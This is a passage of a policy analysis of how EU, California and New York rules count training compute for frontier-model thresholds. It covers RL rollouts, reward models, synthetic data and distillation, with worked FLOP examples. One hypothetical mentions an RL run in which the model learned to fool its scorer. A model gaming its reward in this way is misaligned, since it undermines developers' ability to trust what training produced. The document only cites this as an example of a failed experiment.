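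Whether a model is a frontier model could depend on which reading is used. Suppose the developer in the example had pre-trained its model with 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding only the updates would bring the total to 9.4 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. Adding the rollouts too would bring it to 1.06 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

By the same argument, running a reward model counts, because the algorithm needs scores to separate good rollouts from bad ones. Whether training the reward model counts is a harder question. That training prepares for reinforcement learning, but it updates a different model, and the threshold concerns the computing used to train the frontier model itself. The amount of computing may be large. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory might generate millions of responses to build a reward model, using substantial computing for both inference and training.

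Both states also count integer operations, the whole-number arithmetic that ordinary processors do when they run software. Reinforcement learning uses more of these than pre-training does, because developers have models work inside simulated websites, code repositories and office programs, but they add little to the total. Kourabi and Patel report that the infrastructure at laboratories such as Moonshot, which develops Kimi, can run more than 10,000 such environments at once. If each environment used ten processor cores, and each core performed 10^10 operations per second, together they would perform 10^15 operations per second. That is about the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and a large training run uses thousands of those chips.

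California could still clarify its definition. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which invited public comments until 1 June 2026, lists what the department must consider before it recommends changes to the definition, including whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered and whether a developer can tell before training starts that it will be. The first consideration favours counting the whole run, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, but would need the developer's internal records to separate updates from rollouts.

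The second consideration is awkward for any rule that includes reinforcement learning. Before pre-training, a developer chooses the model's size and the number of tokens, and can multiply them to estimate the compute. Before reinforcement learning, it does not know exactly how many rollouts will reach the update, and it may keep training for as long as the model improves. Counting all the rollouts at least makes f less important, because the 2PG for writing them is the same however many the developer later discards.

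### The European Union

The European Commission's annex on training compute does not use the term "reinforcement learning". It mentions two components of it, reward models and value functions (models that estimate how well an attempt is going), and excludes the computing used to train them. The general rules therefore determine whether the rest of the computing used for reinforcement learning counts.

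The Commission's general rule expressly includes the compute used for updates. It also covers rollouts used in an update, since they contribute to the model's capabilities. For discarded rollouts, the best authority is the rule on synthetic data. A provider that trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible must count the forward passes used to generate the data, including data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps only 10 counts all 100. A rollout is text that a model wrote and a developer used for training, so it fits the description of synthetic data well.

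A provider would gain little by arguing that the synthetic data rule covers datasets prepared before training, while rollouts arise during training. If rollouts are part of the training itself, the case for including them under the general rule is stronger.

A provider has a stronger case for excluding compute when a whole run fails, because the Commission's exception for research that only adds to the staff's knowledge can cover failed experiments. Suppose a company runs reinforcement learning for three weeks, finds that the model has learned to fool the scorer, and starts again from the earlier version. The compute from those three weeks should not count, but the compute used for rollouts discarded during the second, successful run should, because discarding them was part of how that run worked.

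Counting the computing used to generate rollouts can put a smaller model over the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 10 trillion tokens, and a quarter of them are used in the updates. The updates add 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 9.75 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. Generating the rollouts takes another 10^24 FLOP, and including it brings the total to 1.075 × 10^25.

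The Commission's suggested shortcut for language models, 6 operations per parameter per training token, counts only the compute for updates if a provider enters only the tokens used in them. For the reinforcement learning stage in the first example, that leaves out 57% of the compute, well outside the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows. Providers may use any method that is accurate enough, so they can add the missing 2PG.

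#### Reward models

The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models but does not mention the compute used to run them. The better view is that running a reward model counts under the general rule, since the Commission would have mentioned running as well as training if it had meant to exclude both. A provider could argue that scoring is a kind of evaluation, which the Commission also excludes. But that exclusion covers only "purely diagnostic" work that does nothing to improve the model, whereas a reward model's scores determine how the parameters change.

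Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion for reward models that stay fixed during training: they count the compute used to run these models but not the compute used to train them. Their study isn't entirely consistent, because in a case study of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, they treat another model's ratings of the responses as reusable data and leave them out of the count. The difference may be that those ratings could also help train other models. In reinforcement learning, the scores apply to rollouts that the model generated in its current state, so they are much less useful for training other models.

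The exclusion also creates a problem when a model grades its own work, because the Commission applies it "whether or not" the reward model is the same model as the one in training. DeepSeek's V4, for example, learned to grade its own rollouts. That training updated V4's parameters, so the Commission's general rule requires providers to include the compute, while the exclusion lets them leave it out. A provider in this position could reasonably rely on the exclusion because it is the more specific rule. But the part of a joint update that improved the grading is hard to separate from the part that improved the answers, so including all of the compute is simpler and safer.

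#### The JRC study's test

When it is unclear whether a technique's compute counts, Erben and colleagues propose counting it if the computation directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They give reinforcement learning loops as an example of the second case.

Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the study's test does not count discarded rollouts, because it excludes outputs that never enter an update of the released model. This is a weakness in a test meant to keep compute thresholds meaningful. With f at 1/4, the test would leave out 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the first example, as much as the updates used. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the study's treatment of AlphaGo Zero, which counts the search even though most of the positions examined never became training examples. Those positions arguably count because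 each helped to choose the move that the network learned, but a failed rollout can also help an algorithm to judge the successful ones.

Erben and colleagues would also exempt developers from detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. Two common ways of estimating compute give results that differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The researchers would use the geometric mean of the two, which differs from each by a factor of about 1.18, and they rounded that margin up to 20%. The exemption would let some developers skip the accounting for reinforcement learning altogether. The researchers acknowledge that they had little insight into this kind of training and needed more technical detail to give definite guidance.

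#### Rollouts from customers

Another gap affects all the regimes. Kourabi and Patel say that coding-tool companies such as Cursor post-train their own models partly on data selected from their users. A company could go further and use the answers its model gives paying customers as rollouts, with the customers' reactions as scores. It would then use 2PG of compute for inference it had to do anyway, and only 6PfG specifically for training.

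In California and New York, the company could say that it generated the answers for its customers, not "for" reinforcement learning. In Europe, the Commission's general rule covers whatever contributed to capabilities, which seems to include those answers, but Recital 111 covers only activities intended to enhance capabilities, which seems to exclude them. If the example run had used customer conversations in this way, the count could fall from 2.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 with no change in what the model learned.

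### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning?

The arguments above matter only if reinforcement learning is a large enough share of total training compute. The first public evidence came from two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its V3 base model, which according to Epoch AI took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Over 8,000 steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. For OpenAI's o1, Epoch AI estimated that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%.

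The o1 comparison is weaker than the R1-Zero one. Epoch AI was not certain that o1 started from GPT-4o, and o1 also uses far more compute on each answer, so training did not produce the whole gain. Even so, in both cases a large improvement came from a stage that added modestly to total training compute. Some people conclude that a reinforcement learning operation should count for more than a pre-training operation, but that is an argument about how to design a better rule.

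Public estimates for 2026 vary widely. In January, Kourabi and Patel put post-training at around 5% of pre-training compute for Alibaba's Qwen models, and at probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it launched. They thought Google had increased it for Gemini 3 but still used less than its rivals. They placed OpenAI at the high end and said it had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so for 18 months its progress came entirely from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. These are outside estimates by industry analysts, and the companies have not published their own figures.

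Cursor has gone further than any of these. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, Cursor stated that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold from Composer 1, starting from the same base model. Cursor is a relatively small company with the unusually narrow goal of writing code, so its ratio is weak evidence of what a company training a general assistant would choose. But it shows that post-training can take more than half of the total training compute.

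The newest detailed disclosure, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), suggests the opposite. This developer's report from October lists chip time for each stage of training a model aimed at Indian languages. Reinforcement learning took 763 GPU-hours out of about 53,000, or 1.4%. Fine-tuning took about 17,200 and the longest phase of continued pre-training about 25,100. The figures leave out discarded runs and retries, so the actual chip time for each stage was higher.

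Reinforcement learning's share of chip time can differ from its share of FLOP because chips sit idle for longer than in pre-training. The model generates one token at a time, and the chips often wait for data from memory. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips achieve 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. Their appendix uses a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10%. On either set of assumptions, a developer that splits its budget equally between the two stages would typically perform far fewer operations in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took 1.4% of the chip time for the Indian-language model, so it probably accounts for an even smaller share of that model's FLOP.

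There is some reason to expect reinforcement learning's share of training compute to grow with the total budget. In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues divided fixed compute budgets between pre-training and reinforcement learning to find the split that solved the most puzzles on the first attempt. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. When they gave each model sixteen attempts per puzzle, extra pre-training often helped more than extra reinforcement learning. Their largest pre-training runs used 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold, so the percentages will not carry over to frontier models.

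Epoch AI had forecast that reinforcement learning could soon make up most of training compute. The evidence since then supports that for Cursor and perhaps for OpenAI, but not for Google or Alibaba. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on how reinforcement learning scales "thin", and suggests that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3. Greater efficiency could raise or lower reinforcement learning's share of training compute, since a company that gets more from each operation may do less reinforcement learning or may decide that more of it is worthwhile.

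If reinforcement learning is 5% of the total, counting or excluding rollouts changes the total by 2 or 3%, which matters only for a model almost exactly at a threshold. At Cursor's ratio, it matters a great deal. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers report rollouts, updates and scoring separately, but none of the disclosures above does so. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, uses the same amount for reinforcement learning with rule-based scoring, and uses a quarter of its rollouts in updates. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, over the European threshold. If the developer counts only the updates from reinforcement learning, it reports 8.6 × 10^24 and does not have to notify the Commission.

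## Does the computing used to generate training data count?

The European Union counts the computing used to generate training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. The California and New York acts do not mention it, and lawyers could argue either way. Rollouts are also text that a model writes for training, but they belong to one reinforcement learning run and are of little use afterwards. By contrast, a developer can store synthetic data, reuse them for several models, buy them or publish them, and each of these complicates the count.

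### How developers make synthetic data

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. It collects problems from textbooks or has a model invent new ones. A model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program, a reward model or another general-purpose model scores them. The developer discards solutions that are wrong, badly written or repetitive, and trains on the rest. A developer can produce ordinary training text in a similar way, by having a model rewrite web pages as textbook passages.

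Developers often use outside models to help generate training data. Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute prepared preference data for Tülu 405B. The institute ran prompts through its own model and a pool of outside models, had another capable model grade all the answers, and used a subset to make pairs of better and worse answers. The method came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that drew on 17 models. Many were closed models whose developers had not disclosed their compute.

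Writing a token and grading it each take one forward pass, at 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes 6. Let the generator have Q active parameters, the grader R and the model in training P, and let the developer keep a fraction k of what the generator writes. Then:

compute per token kept ≈ (2Q + 2R) / k + 6P

When the generator is the same size as the model being trained and a simple program does the grading, generating the data takes a third as much compute as training on them if the developer keeps every sample. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, generation takes 3.3 times as much compute as training on the kept samples. At one in a hundred, it takes 33 times as much. Erben and colleagues mention one in ten and one in a hundred as rates a developer might use, and they conclude that nobody can assign a fixed amount of compute to a synthetic sample.

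The best-known figure is for phi-4, a small model that Microsoft released in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. The estimate is rough because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example because Microsoft used an unusually large share of synthetic data. At the same ratio, a model pre-trained with between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would cross the European threshold if the compute used to generate its data were counted.

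No frontier developer appears to have published a comparable figure since. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute leave out synthetic data generation, so a model it estimates at slightly below 10^25 could be above the threshold under the European rule.

Synthetic data can also improve a model much more than the compute used would suggest. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45% to 68%. The extra compute was about 2% of that used in the original training. Even if a threshold counts the compute used to generate data, it will still miss gains of this kind.

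### The European rule

Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider counts the compute used to generate all its private synthetic data, including data it discards. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with the earlier consultation draft, lists more detailed instructions on synthetic data among the changes.

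There are two exceptions. A provider need not count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". It may also leave out compute used for failed experiments in synthetic data generation if it discards the results.

The second exception is hard to reconcile with the rule on discarded samples. Suppose a developer generates a trillion tokens with one set of instructions, finds them all useless, rewrites the instructions and generates another trillion, of which it keeps a tenth. The compute for the first trillion falls under the exception, while the compute for the second counts in full. A developer that discards most of its samples might therefore be tempted to divide its work into batches and call the worst ones failed experiments. The Commission's wording provides a reasonable basis for rejecting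 this, since the exception covers only compute that improves the model through "lessons learnt by humans". Staff learn nothing from a batch that an automatic filter rejects, and that batch is part of the same search for usable data as the batches the developer keeps.

It is less clear whether grading counts, because the Commission mentions only the forward passes "used to generate the data". Its general rule probably includes grading, for the same reason that it includes running a reward model.

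The same question arises when a developer uses a model to select human-written text. A model with 30 billion active parameters that grades 100 trillion tokens of web pages uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the European threshold, without producing any synthetic data. The general rule seems to cover this computing too, but the guidelines do not mention it, and a provider could compare it to ordinary data cleaning, which is not generally considered training.

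### California and New York

The California Legislature included "computing for the original training run" in its total for training compute, and the New York State Senate used the same words in the amended RAISE Act. Whether the computing used to generate synthetic data counts depends mostly on how "for" and "run" are interpreted.

The word "for" supports counting this computing, because a developer that generates text only to pre-train a model has used that computing for the training run, even though the generation happened before the run started. The list of stages is probably a minimum, so a court could also treat generation as computing that the model was "trained using", even if it is not part of the run. And if generation did not count, a developer could stay under the threshold with an equally capable model by using less compute in pre-training and more to produce better data.

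A developer would reply that the data existed before the training run began. The EU named synthetic data generation in its 2024 law. A year later, California's legislators passed SB 53, which named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning instead. New York's legislators then copied California's list without adding to it. The omission is weak evidence of what the legislators intended, but a court could reasonably ask why two legislatures left out an activity that a well-known law had just named.

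Law firms paraphrase the clause in ways that suggest different answers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) keeps the statute's phrase "computing for". The law firm Davis Polk describes New York's threshold as including compute "used in original training runs", which would more naturally exclude computing used to generate data beforehand.

The narrower reading, which excludes computing used to generate training data, looks slightly better for pre-training data, because "run" is a specific word and the legislatures could easily have chosen a wider one. It looks worse for fine-tuning data, because the statutes also count computing "for any subsequent fine-tuning", and writing the example answers is a large part of that activity. A developer could therefore have to count the computing used to generate a set of worked solutions if it used them in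 fine-tuning, but not if it mixed them into the pre-training data.

### The same data from three sources

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 28 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic. To produce them, the developer generated 5 trillion tokens using a model with 200 billion active parameters, which took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It then scored all 5 trillion using a grader with 20 billion active parameters, which took another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and kept the best 2 trillion.

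| How the developer gets the data | Total under the Commission's guidelines | Who could calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Generates them in-house and keeps them private | 1.06 × 10^25 (over) | The developer |
| Buys the same 5 trillion tokens through another company's paid service and grades them itself | 1.06 × 10^25 (over), if the buyer knew the generator's size | Neither company alone |
| Downloads the finished 2 trillion tokens from another organisation's public release | 8.4 × 10^24 (under) | Perhaps nobody, but nobody has to |

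The developer that generates its data in-house has all the numbers in its own records. It exceeds the threshold only because discarded samples count. If only the 2 trillion tokens it kept counted, its total would be about 9.3 × 10^24 operations.

The buyer should count the same 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because the Commission's rule depends on whether the data are public, not on whose chips generated them. This figure is harder for the buyer to calculate, because it knows how many tokens it received but the seller would not normally disclose the size of its model. If the buyer orders a finished dataset, it also does not know how many samples the seller discarded.

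Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest that developers in this position estimate the compute from context and from the market price of computing. If the service charges $1 per million tokens, the buyer pays $5 million, which would cover 2.5 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour. If the chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed, the range that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, they perform between 4.5 × 10^23 and 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The buyer's total is then between 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which could fall on either side of the threshold, and this estimate does not yet allow for the seller's profit margin, which the buyer would have to guess. The Commission asks for the provider's best judgement and a record of its assumptions, so a careful buyer could in good faith report a figure below 10^25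 for a model that is above it.

The AI Office could estimate the computing used to generate the data better than either company could. Erben and colleagues explain that all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including design specifications, and give relevant parts to the AI Office on request. If the seller also offers its model in the EU, officials could in principle get the token count from one company and the generator's size from the other.

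Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, which the European Commission says must cover synthetic data. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office would enforce this duty from that date. Officials can learn from the summary that a provider used synthetic data, but the summary does not record the compute used to generate it.

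Multiplying every figure by ten gives the equivalent American case. The developer's total is 8.4 × 10^25 operations if generation does not count, which is under the threshold, and 1.06 × 10^26 if it does, which is over. If the developer bought the data, it has another argument against counting generation in either state, because the acts define a frontier developer partly by the computing power that the person "has used". A developer that rents chips is clearly using computing power, but one that buys text seems to be buying a finished product.

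#### Publishing one's own data

The developer in the table could also generate the data itself and then publish it. The Commission's exception does not require that someone else released the data or that it was public before training began. Read literally, the exception would lower the total from 1.06 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^24. Officials could say that the 3 trillion discarded tokens still count because the developer published only the samples it kept, but even then the total would be about 9.7 × 10^24.

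The Commission would have good grounds to refuse the exception to a provider that publishes its own synthetic data. It made the exception because a provider may be unable to tell synthetic text from other public text, but a provider can recognise a dataset it made itself. Although publishing gives competitors the data for free, that will not deter a company that likes to release its work openly. The guidelines would be clearer if the exception covered only data that others had published.

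### The case for leaving it out

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They argue that such data resemble human-written data, because a developer can store them and use them to train different models, and nobody counts the effort that went into writing human text. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a rule that counted this compute, because it is difficult to find the synthetic parts of a dataset and guess which model wrote them, and a developer cannot see how much compute a closed service used. In the Tülu example, they would not count the compute used to write the answers, but they would count the compute used to calculate the probabilities that the institute's own model assigned to them, which are useless for training any other model.

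They admit that recital 111 points the other way, and that synthetic data generation "should therefore count" towards the cumulative total.

The argument about audits is strong for text collected from the web but weak for text the developer generated, because the developer has the logs. Reusability is also a poor reason to exclude this compute. Companies make many later models from one base model, yet everybody counts the compute that went into the base model. If a developer uses the same synthetic data for five models, it can count the full compute for each instead of dividing it among them, since the threshold concerns what went into each model.

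The Commission accepted the argument about audits only for public data, where it is strongest, and otherwise followed the recital. This is a sensible compromise, although it doesn't solve the problem for companies that buy data. Erben and colleagues had warned against treating companies that generate data in-house differently from those that acquire it elsewhere. The guidelines apply the same rule to both, but only companies that generate their own data can give an exact figure for the computing used.

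Casper and colleagues would count more than the Commission expressly does. They would include the compute used to create, curate and compress datasets, because these activities are integral to the model's capabilities even though they do not change its parameters. They fear that developers will otherwise move compute into whatever the rules exempt. They would also count purchased data and queries to outside services, and exempt only open resources that a developer obtains free from others. They reason that anything everyone can download gives no developer a special advantage, which is a better justification than the Commission's. They suggest that regulators still count a resource that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the model. This would stop most attempts to avoid the threshold by publishing resources before using them.

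Casper and colleagues' approach requires a great deal of bookkeeping, and "curation" has no obvious limit, so it could include even a small program that removes duplicate pages. They would deal with doubtful cases through itemised reports in which developers justify what they left out. Their position is persuasive for large grading jobs like the one that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but small jobs use too little compute to matter.

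Even a complete count of compute would treat two similar datasets differently if people wrote one and a model generated the other. Machine-written data are cheap but take a lot of compute. A developer close to the threshold could avoid using that compute by paying more for mathematicians to write its worked solutions, which would keep the total at 8.4 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to bring a model under the rules.

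### Training environments built by models

Developers now use models to generate more than text for other models to imitate. Moonshot used models to generate training environments for Kimi K2, including tool descriptions, tasks and rubrics for scoring attempts. Epoch AI notes that current counting rules do not neatly capture the compute used to generate such environments.

Writing the environments takes little compute. A generator with 200 billion active parameters would use 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of the European threshold, to write a million environments of 100,000 tokens each. Checking them can take much more, because a developer needs to know that each task is possible but not trivial, and one way to find out is to have a model attempt it many times. If the same model made 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens at each environment, it would use 4 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning began.

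The European Commission's rule on synthetic data fits the task descriptions, which are inputs to the model during training, better than it fits these trial attempts. The attempts should still count under the general rule, because their results determine which environments the model will train in and so, like a reward model's scores, shape what it learns. A provider might nonetheless call them diagnostic and exclude them.

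The California and New York laws do not name reinforcement learning environments either, but their clause covers computing "for" reinforcement learning, and an environment has no other use. A developer subject to these laws probably has to count the compute used to build and test environments, even if it can leave out the compute used to generate its pre-training data.

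## Does the teacher model's computing count when a smaller model is distilled from it?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to run it during distillation. New York passed a law in 2025 that covered some distilled models because of their teacher, even if their own compute was far below the usual threshold. The state repealed that provision in March 2026. California's law has never mentioned distillation. The question matters because distillation can give a model trained far below a compute threshold much of the ability of one trained far above it.

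### Three amounts of compute

Suppose a developer has a large model with 400 billion active parameters, which it pre-trained on 50 trillion tokens. It wants a cheaper model for everyday use, so it pre-trains a student with 50 billion active parameters on 26 trillion tokens of ordinary text. It then distils the teacher into the student on another 3 trillion tokens, and the teacher calculates its probabilities for every one of those tokens. The compute falls into three parts:

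- Training the student: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2.9 × 10^13) = 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- Running the teacher: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training the teacher: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The student's own training compute is under the European threshold of 10^25. Adding the compute used to run the teacher brings the total to 1.11 × 10^25, which exceeds that threshold. Adding the teacher's training compute as well brings the total to 1.31 × 10^26, which also exceeds the American threshold.

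Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. For each distilled token, the teacher uses 2 operations per active parameter and the student uses 6, so the teacher takes more compute if it has over three times as many active parameters as the student. If the developer in the example had distilled on all 29 trillion tokens, running the teacher would have taken 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher uses the same compute per token if it generates the text, not counting text that the developer discards. If the student generates the text and the teacher assesses it, as in DeepSeek's V4, generating the text adds a little more compute.

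A developer that built its own teacher has records of all three amounts. One that used an open model knows the model's size, and the model's maker may have published the number of training tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. One that used a competitor's closed model knows how many tokens it received but not the model's size or training compute.

| Amount | Example (FLOP) | If the teacher is a competitor's closed model | Commission guidelines | California and New York |
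|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 8.7 × 10^24 | Known | Counts | Counts |
| Running the teacher | 2.4 × 10^24 | Can only be estimated | Counts, unless the output is public | Unclear |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 | Unknown | Does not count | Probably does not count |

### How the European position changed

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) set out a draft position that counted compute used for a model's training or for work that fed directly into it, such as generating synthetic data. It excluded work done before the large pre-training run, such as prototyping and small test runs. It did not mention distillation.

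Casper and colleagues nonetheless cite the draft as support for counting teacher models. Their reading is possible, because a teacher's outputs feed directly into the student's training. But the teacher is trained before it produces those outputs, and a developer could have argued that the compute for that training belonged with the earlier work the draft left out. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, complained in its consultation reply that it was unclear how far distillation counted.

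The Commission's final guidelines of July 2025 list "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the compute that providers need not count. The Commission gives no reason for this exclusion, although it gives one for excluding public synthetic data. The exclusion reversed the Commission's earlier position if Casper and colleagues read the draft correctly. If they did not, it was the Commission's first answer to the question.

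The Commission's guidelines contain no rule that a distilled version of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must count the compute used to create the original, though some legal summaries, including one in Technology's Legal Edge, say they do. The 10^23 figure is the Commission's rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. For that test, a provider counts only compute that directly updates the model's own parameters, which clearly excludes the teacher's training. The mistake may come from a nearby passage that lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

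#### Running the teacher

The exclusion covers only the compute used to "train" a parent model, so the compute used to run that model falls under the Commission's other rules. If the teacher generates text that the provider keeps private, the rule on synthetic data applies, and the provider also counts the compute used for text it discards. If the teacher only assigns probabilities to existing text, it creates no new text, but the Commission's general rule still covers the compute because it contributes to what the student learns.

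The example student therefore has a total of 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must notify the Commission. If the provider had used the same teacher for 1 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion, and ordinary text for the rest, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider would not have to notify the Commission.

#### Students that start from the teacher's parameters

The exclusion does not clearly apply when the student starts from part of the teacher. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built DistilBERT this way in 2019 as a compact version of Google's BERT language model. It copied every second layer of BERT into the student and then distilled BERT into it.

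The Commission requires a provider that builds a model from existing parameters to count the compute used to train those parameters. In a case like DistilBERT, where the student starts with parameters copied from its teacher, this rule includes the teacher's training compute, but the list of compute to leave out also covers it. Including it is probably the better reading, because the copied parameters would bring in that compute even without distillation. A developer that wants to keep the teacher's training out of its total would need to start the student from random parameters.

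The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. It might therefore also treat a teacher and student as one model if a provider makes the student directly from its own teacher, with no separate pre-training run. The student would then have the same legal status as the teacher, so the provider would gain nothing by leaving the teacher's training out of the student's count.

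#### Moving compute into the teacher

The exclusion also changes how much of a reasoning model's training counts. Before V4, DeepSeek used a joint reinforcement learning stage, and the compute for that stage counts. DeepSeek instead distilled specialist models into V4. Those specialists are parent models, so the compute used to train them apparently need not count.

V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so its legal status could depend on whether the specialists' compute counts. If ten specialists had each trained on 80 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, together they would have used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to bring the total to just over 10^25. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek chose this recipe for legal reasons, but a developer that wanted to stay under the threshold could move its reinforcement learning into specialists in the same way.

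Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, however much compute its provider used. A very capable student model can therefore be subject to the full duties even if its training compute is below 10^25 floating-point operations. However, the European Commission notes that the duty to notify currently depends on compute thresholds alone, so the provider would have to recognise the model's status itself or wait for the Commission to designate it.

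### New York's distillation provision

New York's original RAISE Act covered models above its main threshold and also any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

The act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The definition did not specify how similar the capabilities had to be, and it may not have covered reinforcement learning in which the larger model only scored the smaller one's attempts.

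Under the provision, a student was a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student itself had cost more than $5 million. The teacher's compute was not added to the student's total, so a developer did not need to know exactly how much the teacher had used. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, so the effective threshold for a distilled model was about 1/22 of the ordinary one. The example student would have been a frontier model, because its teacher was one and its own training would have cost nearly $10 million.

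The bill text quoted in the commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* also required the teacher to pass the main threshold itself, so a student distilled from another distilled student did not qualify. Without that requirement, every later model trained on an earlier student's outputs could have been covered if it cost enough.

The act placed duties only on large developers, defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have had a frontier model but no duties. The provision would mainly have affected companies that already trained very large models. It would have done little about outsiders copying those models, but it was useful against a company that tried to avoid duties by releasing only a small model distilled from its own large one.

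New York's March 2026 amendments removed the distillation provision. Hochul's complaint that the original act lacked specificity could apply to it, but she does not seem to have given a separate reason for removing it. The simplest explanation is that New York replaced its whole definition with California's, which had no such provision.

#### What California's wording leaves open

SB 53 counts computing for "the original training run" and for later modifications to "a preceding foundation model". A teacher is a foundation model that came before the student, but distillation trains a different model rather than modifying the teacher. On the ordinary reading, then, the original training run is the student's own, and the teacher's training does not count unless the student started from the teacher's parameters.

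Whether running the teacher counts is less clear. If the developer distils during fine-tuning, the compute seems to be "for" fine-tuning, which the act expressly includes. If the developer uses the teacher to generate text before pre-training, the arguments are the same as for other synthetic data. If the teacher calculates probabilities as the student trains, it does part of the work of the training run, so the case for counting that compute is stronger than for text generated months earlier.

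The same words may mean something slightly different in New York because of the repeal. A developer there could argue that the legislature considered distillation and decided to leave it out. This argument works well against counting the compute used to train the teacher, but less well against counting the compute used to run it, because the repealed provision concerned which models were covered, not how to add up their compute.

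Federal legislation may also leave this question open. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act largely follows the states' definitions of a frontier model.

### How much compute distillation saves

Leaving out the teacher's compute matters more when distillation saves a lot of compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which has the estimate most relevant to the legal debate, concludes that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to as little as about a tenth.

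The evidence for that figure is weak. Much of it compares model sizes. DistilBERT was 40% smaller than BERT, and TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller. Microsoft's Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, had only 13 billion parameters. But a smaller model takes less compute to train whether or not it has a teacher, so these comparisons show a saving only if the student is as capable as the teacher, and students are usually somewhat less capable. DistilBERT kept about 97% of BERT's performance on language-understanding tests.

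Other evidence comes from reinforcement learning agents that learned games and simulated tasks. New agents helped by already trained ones matched an agent trained from scratch in about 9.6 times fewer steps, and in other experiments the saving was 10 to 15 times. The saving fell to 2 to 5 times when the new agent had to surpass the old one. These results may not carry over to language models, which learn mostly from text.

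The most direct comparison Pistillo and Villalobos plot is between language models trained with and without distillation. The best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that none of the underlying experiments was designed to measure this. A 2.5-fold saving looks like a better estimate than a 10-fold one for general language ability.

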